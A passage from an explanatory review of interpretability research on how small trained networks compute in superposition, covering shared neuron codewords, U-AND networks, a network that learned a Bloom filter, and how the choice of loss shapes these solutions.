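To check that the choice of neurons identifies the feature, they took the activity that feature i produces in its codeword and placed it on the codeword of feature j, for every pair with codewords of the same length. Output j was the highest every time. This rules out the exact activity levels as what identifies the feature, but the test would also pass with quite noisy outputs, since it only compares which output is highest.

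A reconstruction of the trained network uses the list of codewords and three numbers: the weight inside a codeword, the weight outside it, and the scale of a pseudoinverse readout. Its loss is 1.13 times that of the trained network. Replacing the learned codewords with designed ones shows how much the choice of codewords matters. In a regular code, all codewords have the same length and every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords.

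| Input weights | Readout | L⁴ loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Random code, two values | Pseudoinverse | 1.90 |
| Random code with reduced overlaps, two values | Pseudoinverse | 1.36 |
| Regular code, two values | Pseudoinverse | 1.67 |
| Regular code with reduced overlaps, two values | Pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| Learned code, two values | Pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Learned code, two values | Trained for these weights | 1.06 |
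| Learned code, every weight fitted separately | Pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| Trained weights | Trained | 1.00 |

The designed codes in the table use five neurons per feature. The best of them does as well as the learned code, so the network's exact assignment of neurons to features seems to matter little. Low overlap matters much more, as expected under a loss that mainly penalizes the largest errors.

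The last 12% or so remains partly unexplained. The weights inside a codeword are not all equal, and making them equal raises the loss. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation. But when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the weights of a regular code, where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, the weights varied almost as much. They also can't fully explain why the trained readout differs slightly from a pseudoinverse.

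They see the network as an instance of the random sparse codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed, but admit that the match is only suggestive. The network works with continuous values, and one active feature is enough to make a neuron fire, whereas neurons in the U-AND construction have a bias of −1 and need two active inputs. Like the absolute-value network, the trained network never combines features.

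Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested whether the solution depends on giving each feature its own input coordinate. Restoring the random embedding in 1,000 dimensions changed almost nothing, but 1,000 dimensions have plenty of room for 100 features. With an embedding of only 50 dimensions, the input features are themselves in superposition, and the coefficient of variation rose to 0.20. It was 0.06 for 1,000 features in 500 dimensions with 500 neurons. The errors were still fairly evenly spread in both cases, but the researchers did not check whether these networks used the same code, and they call the results only indications.

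### Networks trained on U-AND

A network that has to compute the AND of every pair of inputs cannot treat its features separately. Jake Mendel, one of the researchers who proposed this task, described in a forum comment how the group trained small networks on it. They trained a layer of 100 neurons on 100 inputs, and did the same for exclusive or (XOR). When they replaced the first layer with frozen random weights and trained only the readout, the errors were about as small as before.

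Nearly all of the errors were below 1/4, the error that an affine function of the inputs achieves for AND without any neurons. Mendel still considered the evidence weak, because the group had no good standard for how small the errors should be. But the comparison suggests that training the first layer added little, which led the group to their theorem about random weights.

If few inputs are active, almost every AND is 0, so a network can achieve a low L^p loss with a small exponent p by outputting 0 for everything. The group found that an L^p loss with extra weight on the outputs that should be 1 worked best. With this weighting, lower exponents might even be better for training.

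*Compressed Computation*, by Adam Newgas, studies trained U-AND networks in more detail. Despite its title, it is not about the model with 50 neurons. His standard network has 100 inputs, exactly three of them active, and 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 ANDs. On each input, three pairs have both members active, 291 have one and 4,656 have none. He weighted the squared-error loss so that these three groups counted equally, which makes a missed AND count about 1,500 times as much as an equally large false signal in a pair with no active member.

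These networks learned to share neurons, but differently from the sparse construction. Each neuron reads every input with one of two weights, which seem to be assigned at random. Typical values are 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four classes according to the weight they give each input. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, each class has the following activity.

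| Inputs | Both weights 0.1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | −0.25 and 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last classes, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is AND. Other combinations of the four columns give XOR or any other function of the two inputs. A third active input adds noise to every neuron, and the readout reduces this noise by averaging over the many neurons in each class.

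Every neuron contributes to every AND in this solution. This held even when Newgas allowed one neuron per AND, enough for an exact solution without sharing. Weight decay probably encourages this sharing, because it penalizes one large weight more than many small ones with the same total effect. Newgas also estimates, using approximations he has not proved, that the dense solution has less noise than the sparse construction when few inputs are active. The two are hard to compare at this size because the formula for the sparse construction would connect each neuron to about two thirds of the inputs, so it would not be very sparse.

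With ten or more active inputs, the networks tended not to compute the ANDs, especially when they had no more neurons than inputs. Some networks output roughly 0.4 × (x₁ + x₂) for each pair. For a simple sum, a multiplier of 0.4 would minimise the weighted loss. With a multiplier of a, the errors are a for one active input and 1 − 2a for two, and a² + (1 − 2a)² is smallest at a = 0.4.

Newgas repeated the test with a frozen random first layer and got a similar readout. Two-valued weights lower the loss by only a constant factor, and he doubts that such a clean pattern would appear outside toy models. So these networks do compute ANDs in superposition, but random mixing accounts for much of that ability. Training clearly does have to learn the readout, which contains far more weights than the layer it reads.

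### A network that learned a Bloom filter

Alex Gibson's *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters* (2026) describes a task with discrete answers. The network receives a weighted sum of the vectors for a few tokens from its vocabulary. It must assign equal probability to each of those tokens and zero to all others, regardless of the weights. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the network cannot keep a separate dimension for each token.

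A Bloom filter is a compact way to store a set. Each possible member has a short list of positions, called its hash, and storing a member switches those positions on. An item counts as a member if all of its positions are on. If the stored members have the hashes {1, 4, 7} and {2, 4, 9}, then positions 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9 are on, so an item with the hash {1, 2, 9} is wrongly counted as a member. A Bloom filter can make this mistake, but it never misses a real member.

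The trained network has much the same structure as Gibson's hand-designed one. Each weight into its hidden layer is either large and positive or small, which gives each token a sparse binary hash. The sum of the input tokens has different strengths at different positions, and the hidden layer flattens these to roughly "on" and "off". The output for each token then depends on how many of its positions are on. The pattern of large weights into the layer exactly matches the pattern of negative weights out of it, as in the hand-designed network.

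The network's mistakes support this reading. In the rare cases where it gave probability to a wrong token, the hashes of the correct tokens covered that token's hash. Near misses, with a single uncovered position, each received a similarly small probability. Gibson cannot yet explain why the correct tokens get nearly equal probabilities, and he calls the mechanistic account incomplete.

This network is often exactly right and occasionally wrong by a whole token, while the L⁴ network is always slightly wrong. The losses help explain the difference. Gibson used a softmax to convert the outputs to probabilities and trained with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. The softmax gives almost zero probability to any token whose output is well below the highest ones, so it filters out interference much as the output ReLU does in the 2022 models. The network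 still has to keep the outputs for wrong tokens clearly below those for the right ones, but how far below doesn't matter.

### Was changing the task enough?

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the compressed-computation model's network, data and task the same and changed only the exponent in the loss. The solution went from 50 separate neurons to a shared code. This is the only clean comparison among these experiments. Newgas reweighted the squared error, Gibson replaced it, and the 2022 absolute-value network kept it but had a ReLU on each output. None of these experiments shows a network that learned to share neurons under ordinary squared error with a linear readout.

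Linda's earlier runs under squared error support the same conclusion. In those runs, noisy inputs led a network to use almost as few neurons per circuit as it could. She added the noise to imitate a layer in the middle of a network, where features arrive with interference. Using fewer neurons lets less noise through, and if superposition itself neither raises nor lowers squared error, even a modest benefit like this can determine how many neurons each circuit uses. Linda and Phil give no figures for these runs and do not say whether another loss would have changed the results, so the runs are weaker evidence than the change of exponent.

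For a trained network to compute in superposition, it seems that either large errors must count for more than many small ones, or something must remove the small ones before the loss is calculated. A higher exponent in the loss gives large errors more weight, and an output ReLU or a softmax can remove small ones. In a deeper network, the next layer of neurons could perhaps remove them too, even under squared error, because the loss would apply only to the final outputs and not to the noisy intermediate values. This would be the commenter's third proposal, a task with several steps. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim list deeper networks as future work, and they want to know whether training would produce anything like the error-correcting layers that Hänni and colleagues designed by hand.
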